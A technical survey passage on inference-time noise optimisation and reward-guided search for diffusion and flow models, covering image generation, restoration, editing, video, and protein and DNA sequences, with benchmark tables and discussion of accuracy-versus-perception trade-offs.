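In the FLUX runs, preconditioning raised the target reward, the Aesthetic Score, by 2.9 points but barely changed the held-out rewards. PickScore rose from 0.219 to 0.220, HPSv2 from 0.296 to 0.299 and ImageReward from 0.83 to 0.85. This is still a good result, since optimisation without safeguards lowered all three. But it suggests that most of the gain was specific to the Aesthetic Score, and that general quality improved much less than the target score implies.

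The effect on quality depends on which reward is optimised. In a separate test on 1,000 prompts, Hwang and Sung optimised PickScore, which takes the prompt into account. Held-out HPSv2 rose from 0.286 to 0.315, while the Aesthetic Score fell slightly, from 5.71 to 5.62. The HPSv2 gain is encouraging, although HPSv2 shares its CLIP backbone with PickScore.

Using a larger generator is another way to spend compute, and here the choice of metric reverses the conclusion. Dai and colleagues ran three generators with and without RTS, using ImageReward as the target and GenEval as a held-out check:

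| Generator | Parameters | Search | Seconds | ImageReward (target) | GenEval (held out) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 2 billion | None | 1.7 | 0.881 | 0.617 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 2 billion | RTS | 38.7 | 1.464 | 0.744 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 12 billion | None | 9.8 | 0.916 | 0.652 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 12 billion | RTS | 217.7 | 1.470 | 0.754 |
| Qwen-Image | 20 billion | None | 11.2 | 1.213 | 0.769 |
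| Qwen-Image | 20 billion | RTS | 260.4 | 1.521 | 0.863 |

Searching with either smaller model scores far higher on ImageReward than Qwen-Image does without search. On GenEval, however, Qwen-Image without search does better in 11 seconds than FLUX.1-dev does after more than three and a half minutes of search. For anyone with enough memory, a better generator is therefore worth trying before a longer search. Dai and colleagues argue the opposite for people with small GPUs, who can spend more time searching with a smaller model instead of using more memory. At two bytes per parameter, the weights of Stable Diffusion 3 take about 4 GB and those of Qwen-Image about 40 GB. Search is still worthwhile on the largest model, where it raised the GenEval score by 0.094.

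Comparing images directly avoids relying on the target score. *MIRA* (Zhai, Singh and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to choose between images, asking it to consider the prompt, realism and the reward together. The paper's method, also called MIRA, optimises the noise with a penalty on changes in the distribution of output images. On prompts for single animals, MIRA reached lower Aesthetic Scores than DNO and so would have looked worse on a plot of reward against compute, but GPT-4o preferred its images 80% of the time.

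Zhai and colleagues also compared MIRA with sampling-based methods. They measured how long each competitor took per prompt on one A100 GPU with Stable Diffusion v1.5, then gave MIRA the same time. CoDe generates candidates in blocks of denoising steps and keeps the best. The brightness and darkness rewards favour lighter and darker images respectively. MIRA used 8.97 GB of memory.

| Competitor | MIRA's win rate, Aesthetic Score | Darkness | Brightness | Competitor's peak memory |
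|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feynman-Kac steering, 16 particles | 57.78% | 75.56% | 73.33% | 20.55 GB |
| DAS, 8 particles | 37.78% | 77.78% | 80.00% | 23.90 GB |
| CoDe, N = 20 | 55.56% | 73.33% | 77.78% | 24.51 GB |
| Best-of-50 | 53.33% | 80.00% | 82.22% | 2.63 GB |

When the target was the Aesthetic Score, MIRA lost to DAS and was only slightly ahead of the others. A win rate of 37.78% is 17 wins out of 45 prompts, and chance alone would move the result of two equally good methods by about 7.5 percentage points. None of the four Aesthetic Score results is clearly different from an even split, but the darkness and brightness results are. This fits the best-of-N calculation, because a model often produces an attractive animal but rarely a very dark or very bright one, so sampling yields few good candidates for those two targets.

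With equal time, MIRA won 53% of comparisons against best-of-50. In another experiment on the animal prompts, it ran its standard 50 iterations, one for each image best-of-50 generated, and won 62%. The difference could be due to chance, but one would expect a lower win rate with equal time because a gradient iteration takes longer than generating an image.

Ranking the methods by memory gives yet another order. Best-of-N needs the least because it can generate one image at a time and keep only the best so far. The other three competitors need more than twice as much as MIRA, probably because they process many candidates together. Feynman-Kac steering could process its particles in smaller groups and exchange information only when it resamples, which would lower peak memory use but take longer. The memory figures therefore depend as much on these configurations as on the methods.

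### Moving the cost into training

All these methods start again for every image. Amortisation pays for the optimisation once, by training a network to predict its result. In *Noise Hypernetworks*, Eyring and colleagues train a network f that takes a random noise z and predicts a correction, so that the frozen generator M starts from z + f(z). The training loss, averaged over many noises and prompts, is

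½‖f(z)‖² − r(M(z + f(z)))

The second term rewards corrections that lead to better images, and the first keeps the corrections small. The first term approximates the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the corrected noise and white Gaussian noise, which is exactly

E[½‖f(z)‖² + Tr(J) − ln|det(I + J)|]

where J is the matrix of derivatives of f. The last two terms nearly cancel if f changes slowly with its input. If L < 1 limits how fast f can change and the noise contains d numbers, the error is at most d · (−ln(1 − L) − L). For FLUX, with 65,536 numbers, this bound is about 3 for L = 0.01 and about 350 for L = 0.1, so the theory guarantees a close approximation only for very smooth corrections.

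Limiting how far the noise distribution diverges also limits how far the image distribution diverges, because passing two distributions through the same fixed function can't make them easier to tell apart. This limits the average drift across outputs, but an individual image can still change a lot.

In practice, f reuses the generator's weights and trains only small added matrices, which initially produce a correction of zero. Eyring and colleagues trained f on about 70,000 prompts with the same four rewards as ReNO, then tested it on GenEval, whose prompts were not in the training set.

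| Generator | Plain | With the noise network | Best-of-N | ReNO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD-Turbo | 0.49 (0.2 s) | 0.57 (0.3 s) | 0.60 (10 s) | 0.63 (20 s) |
| SANA-Sprint | 0.70 (0.2 s) | 0.75 (0.3 s) | 0.79 (15 s) | 0.81 (30 s) |
| FLUX-schnell, 4 steps | 0.68 (0.7 s) | 0.72 (0.9 s) | Not reported | 0.76 (40 s) |

The noise network recovered about half of ReNO's gain for an extra 0.1 to 0.2 seconds per image. It was also a better use of compute than more denoising steps, since SANA-Sprint scored 0.75 with one step plus one pass of the network, compared with 0.73 with four steps. Fine-tuning SANA-Sprint directly on the same rewards lowered its one-step score from 0.70 to 0.67, so amortisation can also fail if nothing keeps the model close to its original behaviour.

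Whether training pays off depends on how many images the user will generate. The break-even point is

number of images = training time / (search time per image − time per image after training)

Hwang and Sung estimate that fine-tuning takes tens to hundreds of GPU-hours. If it takes 100 GPU-hours (360,000 seconds) and search takes 232 seconds per image, fine-tuning uses less total compute than search after about 1,550 images. This assumes that both methods use the same hardware and produce images of equal quality, and that generating an image after fine-tuning takes negligible time. If the training GPU does twice as much work per second as the search GPU, the break-even point doubles.

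The break-even point is much higher for faster searches. Eyring and colleagues report a budget of six H100 GPUs for three days, or 432 GPU-hours, for their main experiments. If a single network used that whole budget, it would have to replace about 52,000 runs of ReNO on SANA-Sprint, at 30 seconds each, to break even. One network probably needs less, since the budget covers more than one generator.

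The assumption of equal quality favours training even more, because the noise network achieves only half of ReNO's gain. A fair comparison would use a search just long enough to match the network's 0.75. If best-of-N could do that in 2 seconds, training, at 432 GPU-hours, would save compute overall only after more than 900,000 images.

A user can also combine search with fine-tuning. Ye and colleagues applied SES to a version of SDXL already fine-tuned on human preferences with SPO. Fine-tuning had raised the Aesthetic Score from 5.48 to 5.90, and the search raised it to 6.78. A service could therefore use the fine-tuned model for every request and run the search only for the few images that justify the wait.

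## What does latent optimisation do for image restoration?

Image restoration starts from a degraded picture y, such as a blurred, noisy or low-resolution photograph, and tries to recover the original x. A text-to-image user will accept any good picture that fits the prompt. In restoration there is one right answer, and y already rules out most pictures. The usual model of the damage is

y = H(x) + noise

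where H might blur the image, shrink it or erase part of it. Latent optimisation can take y into account by adding a fidelity term to the reward:

maximise r(M(z)) − λ · ‖H(M(z)) − y‖² over z

The fidelity term applies the same damage H to the candidate M(z) and penalises any difference between the result and the damaged image y. The weight λ controls how far the optimiser can depart from y to gain reward. For an old photograph, H is unknown, so this term can't be computed. Instead, the generator has to take y as an input, or the optimiser has to stay close to an initial restoration.

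A restoration can match the degraded image y exactly and still be inaccurate. Shrinking an image by a factor of 4 in each direction leaves one number for every 16, so many different large images shrink to the same small one. The generator fills in the missing detail using what it learned in training, and the reward influences which of these images it produces. A program can check agreement with y at inference, but measuring agreement with the original image x requires a benchmark that includes it.

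### Looking good and being accurate

Blau and Michaeli (2017), in *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff*, proved that these two goals conflict. They define distortion as the average difference between the restoration and the original. Perceptual quality is the distance between the distribution of restored images and the distribution of natural ones, so it doesn't depend on whether any particular restoration is correct. Their central function is

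P(D) = the smallest distance between the two distributions at an average distortion of at most D

Near this limit, a restorer can improve one only by giving up some of the other. This holds for any measure of distortion.

Squared error shows why. The estimate with the lowest expected squared error is the average m of all the originals that could have produced y. Like an early preview, this average is blurred. A restorer that instead draws one image x̂ at random from the possible originals produces perfectly natural pictures. But x̂ and x are then independent draws from the same distribution, so

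E‖x̂ − x‖² = E‖x̂ − m‖² + E‖x − m‖² = 2 · E‖x − m‖²

PSNR, the usual accuracy measure, is 10 · log₁₀(squared pixel range / mean squared error), in decibels. Doubling the mean squared error lowers PSNR by about 3 dB. Natural-looking output never needs more than about twice the error of the most accurate estimate possible, so its PSNR never has to be more than roughly 3 dB lower.

A high reward also differs from perceptual quality in this sense. Blau and Michaeli tested a restorer that returns the most probable original, using noisy grids of handwritten digits and blank squares. As the noise increased, it returned more blanks, so its output stopped resembling the real grids. Maximising a score for each image can likewise produce a set of images unlike natural ones and reduce accuracy.

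Restoration papers report two groups of scores. PSNR, SSIM (similarity of local structure) and LPIPS (distance between neural-network features, lower is better) compare the result with the original. MUSIQ, MANIQA and CLIPIQA score the result without the original. *An Overview of Rate-Distortion-Perception Theory* (2026) calls robust no-reference measures a longstanding challenge. *OARS* (2026) reports that PSNR agreed with human judgements 80.7% of the time for regression-based restorers but only 41.7% for generative ones. On the generative outputs, LPIPS reached 63.8% and CLIP-IQA+, which uses no reference, reached 72.5%. For generative restorers, a lower PSNR is thus weak evidence that people will dislike a picture, though it does mean that the pixels are further from the original.

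### D-Flow: matching the measurement

*D-Flow* (Ben-Hamu, Puny and colleagues, 2024) uses only the fidelity term. It runs a flow-matching model from initial noise, applies H to the result, compares it with y, and backpropagates the difference to the noise. The sampler needs only six function evaluations. The optimiser is L-BFGS, which uses earlier gradients to estimate the curvature of the loss. To start closer to a solution, D-Flow runs the flow backwards from y and blends the resulting noise with a random draw.

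Without a reward or explicit penalty, the sampler itself helps keep the image natural. A small gradient step on the noise moves the image by −JJᵀ∇L, where L is the loss and J is the Jacobian of the whole sampler. Ben-Hamu and colleagues proved that, for a perfectly trained model, J is built from the covariances of the clean images that are still possible at each noise level. The step therefore favours changes that match the ways real images vary. In one run with the class "bulbul", a kind of bird, the intermediate images showed several bulbul species on the way to the target.

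The model's own likelihood could be used as the reward instead, but in one test an ImageNet model assigned a higher likelihood to a photo with its middle blacked out than to the intact photo.

D-Flow stops optimising when the PSNR between H(M(z)) and y reaches a chosen target. If y is noisy, even the true image matches it only up to the noise, so the target is the PSNR implied by the known noise level, about 32 dB in the paper's tests. Optimising further would reproduce the noise. The restorer in *Restore, Assess, Repeat* (2026) instead stops when a quality score computed from the latent no longer improves, or after eight rounds. It doesn't check whether the result agrees with y.

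The table compares D-Flow with RED-Diff, another optimisation method.

| Task | Method | FID (lower is better) | LPIPS (lower is better) | PSNR | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling the resolution | RED-Diff | 3.05 | 0.091 | 33.74 | 0.900 |
| Doubling the resolution | D-Flow | 2.50 | 0.069 | 34.88 | 0.924 |
| Filling in erased regions | RED-Diff | 23.31 | 0.327 | 33.28 | 0.813 |
| Filling in erased regions | D-Flow | 16.92 | 0.327 | 32.34 | 0.759 |

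D-Flow scored best on every measure when doubling image resolution. When filling in erased regions, it produced more natural images but scored lower on PSNR and SSIM, which measure similarity to the original. Methods have to trade naturalness against similarity only when they are near the limit of what is achievable, so a better method can improve both.

D-Flow is slow, taking 10 to 15.5 minutes per 128 by 128 pixel image on a V100 GPU for noiseless tasks. It also requires the degradation operator H to be known.

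### ResFlow-Tuner: searching with a reward

Real photographs rarely come with a known H, so *Tuning Real-World Image Restoration at Inference* (Bai, Duan and colleagues, 2026) adapts FLUX.1-dev to take the degraded image as an input. In the resulting system, ResFlow-Tuner, a small restoration network first cleans up the picture so that a vision-language model can caption it. FLUX then generates the restoration from noise, conditioned on the degraded image and the caption. The adaptation trains 58 million parameters, 0.5% of the model.

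The search takes place during sampling. At each of K chosen time steps, it does the following:

1. Add Gaussian noise to the half-denoised latent to make N candidates.
2. Denoise each candidate a few steps further and predict the finished image.
3. Rank the predictions by Aesthetic Score, CLIP score and ImageReward, and average the three ranks.
4. Keep the best few and continue to the next chosen time step.

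The search is greedy, so it never returns to a candidate it has dropped. ResFlow-Tuner adds noise without the velocity correction needed to keep the flow-matching model's distribution unchanged. Bai and colleagues argue that restoration needs the best image, not a faithful sample from that distribution. But omitting the correction removes one safeguard against drift, and the objective has no fidelity term to replace it. Only the conditioning ties the result to the degraded image y. None of the three rewards takes y as input, and two of them compare the result with a machine-written caption, so a mistake in the caption could steer the search towards the wrong content.

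The results on LSDIR-Val, a set of artificially degraded photographs, improved steadily with the budget:

| Search | Compute | LPIPS (lower is better) | FID (lower is better) | MANIQA | MUSIQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1× | 0.4015 | 22.91 | 0.6032 | 71.47 |
| K = 2, N = 5 | 6× | 0.3874 | 20.87 | 0.6298 | 72.85 |
| K = 4, N = 7 (default) | 15× | 0.3721 | 19.82 | 0.6658 | 74.21 |
| K = 10, N = 15 | 40× | 0.3675 | 18.17 | 0.6878 | 76.33 |

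The search didn't optimise LPIPS, so the improvement in LPIPS is good evidence that the search helps. LPIPS also levels off sooner than MUSIQ, since going from 15 to 40 times the compute increased the LPIPS gain by 16%, compared with 77% for the MUSIQ gain.

Combining the rewards mattered. With the CLIP score alone, MUSIQ fell to 69.88, lower than without a search. With the Aesthetic Score alone, FID rose to 23.25.

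Bai and colleagues count function evaluations and give no run times in seconds. At the speed Dai and colleagues measured for best-of-N on FLUX.1-dev, the default search of 3,750 evaluations would take about 12 minutes per image, and the largest search about 33 minutes.

The comparison above omits PSNR and SSIM, and ResFlow-Tuner did poorly on PSNR against other restorers. On mildly degraded images from DIV2K, another photographic test set, it scored 23.11 dB, while BSRGAN, an older restorer, scored 27.63. Its MUSIQ was much higher, at 75.54 against BSRGAN's 61.81. Bai and colleagues respond that PSNR and SSIM capture perceived quality badly, which is fair for generative restorers. But natural-looking output need not score more than 3 dB below the most accurate restorer possible, and ResFlow-Tuner is 4.5 dB below BSRGAN, which is less accurate than that. Some of the loss in accuracy was therefore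 probably unnecessary. Without a PSNR for the unsearched model, it is unclear whether the search or the underlying restorer caused it.

In a user study of six methods with 64 participants, ResFlow-Tuner came first on 80% of the images. The participants compared pairs of restored images, apparently without seeing the originals, so they could judge how plausible the restored content was but couldn't check that it matched the originals.

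### Test-Time Preference Optimization

*Test-Time Preference Optimization for Image Restoration* (Li, Li et al., 2025) describes TTPO, a three-stage method that starts from an image another restorer has already produced. It can therefore be used after any restorer.

TTPO generates variants of the restored image by encoding it, adding a little noise and denoising it again. It uses three diffusion models at five noise levels, which gives 15 variants in addition to the original restoration. The noise makes up 10 to 30% of the mixture, because 40% changed the structure of the scene.

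**Selection.** MUSIQ, MANIQA and Q-Align, another no-reference scorer, rate the 16 candidates. TTPO puts the three scores on a common scale, averages them, and takes the highest-rated image as the better example and the lowest-rated as the worse. A person can also choose the two images instead.

**Optimisation.** FLUX generates a new image from noise. At each step, TTPO estimates the clean latent x̂ and nudges the half-denoised latent to reduce

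−log σ(β · [similarity(x̂, better) − similarity(x̂, worse)])

The first term has the same form as the loss used to train reward models on pairwise choices. A second term penalises the squared difference between x̂ and the initial restoration, in place of a term for fidelity to y. TTPO doesn't backpropagate through the denoising network, so each update takes little compute. Like other guidance methods, it makes a single sampling run.

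TTPO optimises x̂ rather than returning the better example, because the better example sometimes contains shifted structures, such as a displaced door. It splits the latent into frequencies, applying the preference loss to high frequencies, which carry most of the texture, and the structure term to low frequencies. The two terms would conflict if they both applied to the whole image. All the candidates come from the same restoration, so the worse example usually has nearly the same layout. Pushing x̂ away from the worse example would therefore also push it away from the correct layout, while the structure term pulled it back. TTPO also separates the terms by noise level. Only the structure term applies in the first 30% of the noise range, both apply in the middle, and only the preference loss applies in the last 10%.

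Li and colleagues tested these choices on photographs from the Kodak set that SwinIR, an existing restorer, had denoised:

| Version | MUSIQ | MANIQA | Q-Align |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial restoration | 73.790 | 0.4565 | 3.983 |
| Structure term only | 73.437 | 0.4701 | 4.177 |
| With the preference loss | 73.895 | 0.4798 | 4.240 |
| With the frequency split as well | 74.103 | 0.4857 | 4.242 |
| Full method, with timing | 74.242 | 0.4912 | 4.320 |

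The frequency split helped slightly. More than half of the Q-Align gain came from redrawing the picture with FLUX using only the structure term, before any optimisation for preference. A run took 45 seconds with FLUX in the last stage, or 26 seconds with the smaller Stable Diffusion 3.

Li and colleagues also used the three scores in this table to choose the better and worse examples, so the scores aren't independent evidence. They report three other scores, NIQE, CLIPIQA and LIQE. Across 12 combinations of restorer and task, the selection scores improved in 34 of 36 comparisons, and the other three in only 20 of 36. All three selection scores improved and all three others got worse when OSEDiff, a one-step restorer, was tested on real low-resolution photographs. The drops in CLIPIQA may not mean much, because it matched human choices far less often than the other scores in a preliminary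 test. But NIQE also got worse in seven of the 12 combinations.

The expert study is more encouraging. Eight specialists chose the examples for photographs from the Kodak set and then preferred the optimised images to the initial restorations in most comparisons. Automatically selected examples worked about as well as the experts' choices. But Li and colleagues report no PSNR, SSIM or LPIPS, so how much TTPO reduces accuracy is unknown.

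### Does a higher score cost accuracy?

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Inference-time Scaling with Adaptive Frequency Steering for Image Super-Resolution*, provide the best evidence because they report both groups of scores before and after a search. They tested three diffusion restorers on four datasets. Best-of-10 raised CLIPIQA and MUSIQ in all 12 cases and PSNR in 11. The exception was DiffBIR on DIV2K, where CLIPIQA rose from 0.773 to 0.845 while PSNR fell from 23.64 to 23.46 dB. The reward combined CLIPIQA with similarity to the previous round's result, which probably helped preserve accuracy. Some samples are also just bad, and dropping them improves both groups of scores.

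The choice of scorer matters more once the search does more than pick finished samples. The method proposed by Zhang and colleagues, IAFS, selects among candidates at every step and blends the winner's low frequencies with those of similar candidates. They ran its first round with three different scorers, using the restorer ResShift on ImageNet:

| Scorer used for selection | PSNR | LPIPS (lower is better) | CLIPIQA | MUSIQ | MANIQA |
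|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 23.01 | 0.2371 | 0.586 | 53.18 | 0.419 |
| CLIPIQA | 24.05 | 0.2105 | 0.750 | 59.71 | 0.484 |
| MUSIQ | 23.29 | 0.2134 | 0.716 | 67.76 | 0.539 |
| MANIQA | 23.10 | 0.2124 | 0.704 | 60.97 | 0.605 |

Selecting by each scorer gives the best result on that scorer's own measure. PSNR was nearly 1 dB lower when selecting by MANIQA than by CLIPIQA, though still slightly higher than without a search.

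A score based on a reference image can mislead if the reference is wrong. In later rounds, IAFS uses its previous output as the reference in place of the original image. Of four reward schedules, the one that rewarded only LPIPS similarity to that output had the best LPIPS against the actual original, 0.1976, but the lowest PSNR, 23.24 dB. Zhang and colleagues' preferred schedule, which used LPIPS early and CLIPIQA late, reached 24.13 dB.

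Stronger optimisation makes the conflict easier to see. In *FinPercep-RM*, Liu, Fan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three restorers with CLIPIQA as the reward and tested each on four datasets. In all 12 cases, CLIPIQA rose while MUSIQ, MANIQA and LIQE fell. LPIPS also got worse wherever there was an original to compare with. The fine-tuned restorers produced local artifacts and a painterly look that a single score for the whole image did not reflect. Choosing among ten ordinary samples by a reward that includes CLIPIQA had raised MUSIQ, so CLIPIQA has some use, but it becomes unreliable under much stronger optimisation.

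### Invented detail

Cohen and Kligvasser (2024) proved in *Looks Too Good To Be True* that the minimum uncertainty of a generative restoration model grows with its perceptual quality. Perfect perceptual quality requires at least twice the uncertainty inherent in the problem. A sharper picture can therefore be less reliable, and a viewer cannot tell from the picture alone which details came from the degraded input y.

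Restored text can be checked directly because each letter is either right or wrong. Bai and colleagues ran text recognition software on 200 restored road scenes. It found 49.75% of the text in ResFlow-Tuner's images and 41.57% in those of SUPIR, another diffusion restorer, compared with 56.67% in the originals. ResFlow-Tuner therefore recovered more correct text than SUPIR, despite its low PSNR. The test didn't compare results with and without the search, so this advantage may come from the underlying restorer.

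Faces are harder to check. A small, blurred face could belong to many people, and a reward for sharpness or beauty doesn't favour the right one. TTPO's structure term would keep the head in place, but the preference loss acts on high-frequency detail, which includes some of the fine features that distinguish two similar people. A face restored this way may look good in a family photo, but it shouldn't be used to identify a suspect.

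Blau and Michaeli name medical imaging as a field where accuracy is crucial. A restoration method could add or remove a small lesion in a scan and still closely match a low-resolution measurement. A reward model trained on attractive photographs has not learned to penalise either error.

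## Where do these methods work beyond restoration?

In restoration, the degraded picture limits how far the result can drift during optimisation. Most other tasks have no such picture, so latent optimisation needs another constraint on the result. It also needs a frozen generator that can already produce what the user wants, a reward that can tell that generator's good outputs from its bad ones, and reward calls that take little enough compute to repeat many times.

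*When Inference-Time Reward Steering Hacks the Reward* shows that a reward can stay high even when the generator can't produce what the prompt describes. The experiment set an ImageNet generator to one class and steered it with a prompt for another, using 50 pairs of classes. Steering worked when the classes were similar. With the generator set to pandas and a prompt for a lion, a held-out classifier gave "lion" a probability of 0.81. When the classes were too different, the HPSv2 reward was still 0.34, close to its value for matching classes, but two held-out classifiers gave the prompted class a probability of only about 0.14. ImageReward fell to −0.71, compared with 0.30 for matching classes.

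In image editing, the anchor can be the source image, and for a video of a particular dog, it can be the user's photographs of that dog. When there is only a text prompt, the anchor has to be the model's ordinary behaviour. For example, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Reinforcement Learning for Flow Matching*, run an unoptimised copy from the same starting noise and penalise the optimised latent for moving away from that copy.

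### Editing an existing image

The source image is only a partial anchor for editing, because some of it has to change. Susladkar, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *RewardFlow*, a method presented at CVPR 2026, encode the source as a clean latent z_0, add noise to it, and denoise it again with FLUX or Qwen-Image. Each step changes the half-denoised latent z:

z ← z + η · (v + g_reward + g_tether) + fresh noise

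Here η is the step size and v is the generator's own velocity. The program computes g_reward by carrying the gradient of the combined rewards back through the decoder and the denoising network. The tether, g_tether, is the gradient of

−(λ/2) · ‖ẑ − z_0‖²

where ẑ is the current estimate of the clean latent. This has the same form as the fidelity term in restoration, with the source image in place of the degraded one.

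RewardFlow combines six rewards. Before sampling, GPT-5 splits the instruction into short, separate edits and writes a question and answer about the finished image. Three rewards, from two image-text encoders and HPSv2, score the image as a whole. A fourth matches the text to regions of the image. A fifth uses masks from SAM2, a segmentation network, to check that an object is present and in the right place; its sign is reversed when the edit removes an object. The sixth asks a 3-billion-parameter vision-language model GPT-5's question and rewards a high probability for the correct answer. During sampling, the program gives more weight to rewards that have just fallen and takes smaller steps as the total reward rises.

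The table shows results for Qwen-Image on PIE-Bench, a set of 700 images with editing instructions and masks. Each row adds one reward to those above it. PSNR measures how well the edit preserved the area outside the mask, and the last two columns measure how well the edited image matches the text.

| Reward added | PSNR | Match, whole image | Match, edited area |
|---|---|---|---|
| First image-text encoder | 26.33 | 19.33 | 21.22 |
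| Second image-text encoder | 27.57 | 19.88 | 22.85 |
| HPSv2 | 28.82 | 20.12 | 23.33 |
| Object masks | 29.44 | 21.47 | 24.75 |
| Region matching | 30.12 | 26.47 | 25.91 |
| Question answering | 32.09 | 29.78 | 27.57 |

With only the first reward, the whole-image match was lower than that of any rival editor in the paper's comparison, the lowest of which scored 24.94. Susladkar and colleagues attribute the weakness of global rewards to gradients that spread across the image and change unrelated areas. Region matching and question answering improved the whole-image match most, although the share credited to each reward depends on the order in which they were added.

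Removing the tether, which pulls the whole picture back towards the source, lowered PSNR from 32.09 to 29.98. The match in the edited area also fell, from 27.57 to 26.13, even though the edit was no longer being pulled towards the source. Drift seems to have damaged the edit as well as the background.

On FLUX, RewardFlow reached a PSNR of 31.21 and an edited-area match of 26.62, compared with 29.04 and 23.92 for KV-Edit, a recent editor without reward guidance. However, InstantEdit had a better LPIPS than RewardFlow, at 0.035 against 0.041. RewardFlow used 43 function evaluations and KV-Edit 27, but the real difference in compute is larger, as with other gradient methods.

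The agreement scores are not fully independent of the rewards, several of which also measure image-text similarity. PSNR outside the mask is a better check, though the tether directly encourages a high value. The method can also be tested on text-to-image generation, which has no source image. The supplement to *RewardFlow* reports that, with the tether switched off, the method raised FLUX-schnell's GenEval score from 0.64 to 0.81, compared with 0.72 for ReNO.

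Susladkar and colleagues also present the update as a way to sample from a tilted distribution, which would provide a second anchor. But they derive this by treating the velocity v as the gradient of the log-probability. For a flow-matching path x_t = (1 − t)x_0 + tε, that gradient is −(x_t + (1 − t)v)/t, so the derivation doesn't guarantee that the results stay close to what the model would normally produce.

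### Choosing among half-finished videos

Gradients through a video generator need a lot of memory, so Oshima, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Text-to-Video Alignment with Diffusion Latent Beam Search*, use a search that needs only scores:

1. Start B sampling runs, called beams, from different noises.
2. At each denoising step, draw K versions of each beam's next latent, which differ only in their fresh noise.
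3. Preview each candidate's finished video and score it.
4. Keep the B best of the B × K candidates and continue.

With one beam, this is a greedy search, which can lose the best path through a single scoring error. Using several beams makes that less likely. With 16 or 32 candidates per step, results were best when K was about a quarter to a half of the total.

Oshima and colleagues replace the usual one-step preview with a short deterministic run of up to six steps, which they call lookahead. In their tests, eight candidates with six-step lookahead did as well as or better than 32 with one-step previews. Even two or three steps helped noticeably.

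The choice of reward was harder. Their subject-consistency metric compares each frame t with the first frame and with the one before it:

average over t of ½ · [similarity(frame 1, frame t) + similarity(frame t − 1, frame t)]

A frozen video gets a perfect score on some metrics, including the smoothness metric used by Oshima and colleagues, which deletes every other frame and measures how well a network can reconstruct the deleted frames. They observed that optimising only such metrics can reduce motion.

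They therefore combined six metrics: subject consistency, smoothness, amount of motion, aesthetic quality, freedom from distortions such as blur, and agreement with the prompt. To set the weights, they generated 64 videos per prompt and asked Gemini 1.5 or GPT-4o to rate them. They tried five values for each weight, about 15,600 combinations in all, and kept the combination whose score correlated best with the ratings. The search could then use this score instead of expensive calls to Gemini or GPT-4o.

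Videos chosen this way also received higher ratings from the multimodal judges, but that evidence is limited because the researchers set the weights and ran the search on the same prompts. VideoScore, a separate model trained on human judgements, also gave higher scores, and it was not used to set the weights. Three human raters preferred the beam search's videos to those from best-of-64 for every model and prompt set tested, although the beam search used fewer function evaluations (2,500 versus 3,200). The models included CogVideoX-5B and Wan 2.1-14B, which are much larger than Latte, the generator used for the original ratings.

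However, counting only function evaluations understates the beam search's computation relative to best-of-64, because it leaves out decoding and scoring. With eight candidates at each of 50 steps, the beam search decodes and scores about 400 previews, while best-of-64 decodes 64 finished videos. Oshima and colleagues say that decoding and scoring account for most of the computation. The beam search still led in their timing tests on Latte, but the human comparison didn't hold running time equal. LatSearch avoids much of this decoding by scoring the latents directly.

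The videos were also short, because memory and compute limited the main experiments to 17 frames for CogVideoX and 33 for Wan 2.1, which ran on four H100 GPUs. Even if the search works, the reward calls may take too much compute for longer clips.

### Keeping a subject consistent across frames

*BridgeIV*, by Hu, Huang and colleagues (2025), generates videos of a specific subject, such as one particular dog. It first fine-tunes an image generator on a few photographs of the subject, then adds a network that produces motion. Other modules copy the subject's structure and texture from frame to frame. After these steps, the program freezes the weights and optimises the latent.

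The method takes the finished video latent, adds the noise of the last sampling step, and denoises it again in one step. It then updates the noisy latent using the gradient of two rewards, and repeats the cycle. The first reward compares the average latent inside the subject's outline with the same average in a generated reference image. The second uses CLIP to compare the subject in each frame with the original photographs.

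Hu and colleagues tested 16 subjects with 24 prompts each. CLIP-I and DINO in the table measure how closely the frames resemble the photographs, using different image encoders.

| Version | CLIP-I | DINO |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned image model with motion added | 72.2 | 49.5 |
| With structure and texture modules | 78.9 | 61.1 |
| With latent optimisation as well | 80.0 | 62.6 |

Latent optimisation contributed 1.1 points of the 7.8-point total gain in CLIP-I and 1.5 points of the 13.1-point gain in DINO. DINO is the more independent check, because CLIP-I measures almost the same thing as the second reward. The visible improvement was mostly in colour, which makes sense because the first reward averages features over the whole subject, preserving information about colour but discarding where each feature is.

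Neither reward measures motion, so preserving it doesn't increase either one. Hu and colleagues also report difficulty with people, whose facial details their approach doesn't capture accurately. This is a serious limit because viewers are most likely to notice identity when the subject is a person.

### Orientation, motion and music

Some rewards measure one physical property instead of overall quality. ORIGEN, a 2025 method that Susladkar and colleagues discuss as earlier work, makes objects in a generated image face a requested direction. It uses Langevin sampling, which adds noise to each gradient step. This kind of reward depends on estimating a three-dimensional angle from a flat picture, so it can help only with objects that have a recognisable front, such as a car but not a plain vase.

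In 2024, Karunratanakul and colleagues optimised the noise of a human-motion generator, and Novack and colleagues did the same for a music generator with DITTO. Both fields allow unusually direct rewards, because a program can calculate exactly how far a hand ends up from a target or how closely a recording's loudness follows a chosen curve.

Such a reward is easy to interpret, but it doesn't measure the rest of the output. A figure could reach the target while its feet slide across the floor. The generator has to keep the movement natural, so the anchor is important here too.

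One of the greedy gradient-free search methods that Oshima and colleagues build on comes from a 2024 paper on symbolic music, which is music written as notes. The rules that define the reward in that paper have no gradient.

### Proteins and DNA

A protein is a chain of amino acids and DNA is a chain of bases, so a diffusion model can represent either as a string of letters. A masked diffusion model replaces letters with blanks and learns to fill them in, because Gaussian noise can't be added to a letter. Once the model fills a blank during sampling, the letter normally stays fixed, so early mistakes can't be corrected.

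*Reward-Guided Iterative Refinement in Diffusion Models at Test-Time* (Uehara, Su and colleagues, 2025) solves this by repeatedly blanking out part of a finished sequence. Each of the 50 rounds goes back 10% of the way to a fully blank sequence. The model fills the gaps in small steps. At each step, the method generates several versions, estimates their rewards, and samples one with probability proportional to exp(reward/a), where a is the temperature from the tilted distribution. At the end of each round, it resamples across the whole batch, as Feynman-Kac steering does.

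Going back only a short way leaves few letters missing, which makes the reward estimates more accurate. It also makes a design that already meets a strict requirement less likely to stop meeting it.

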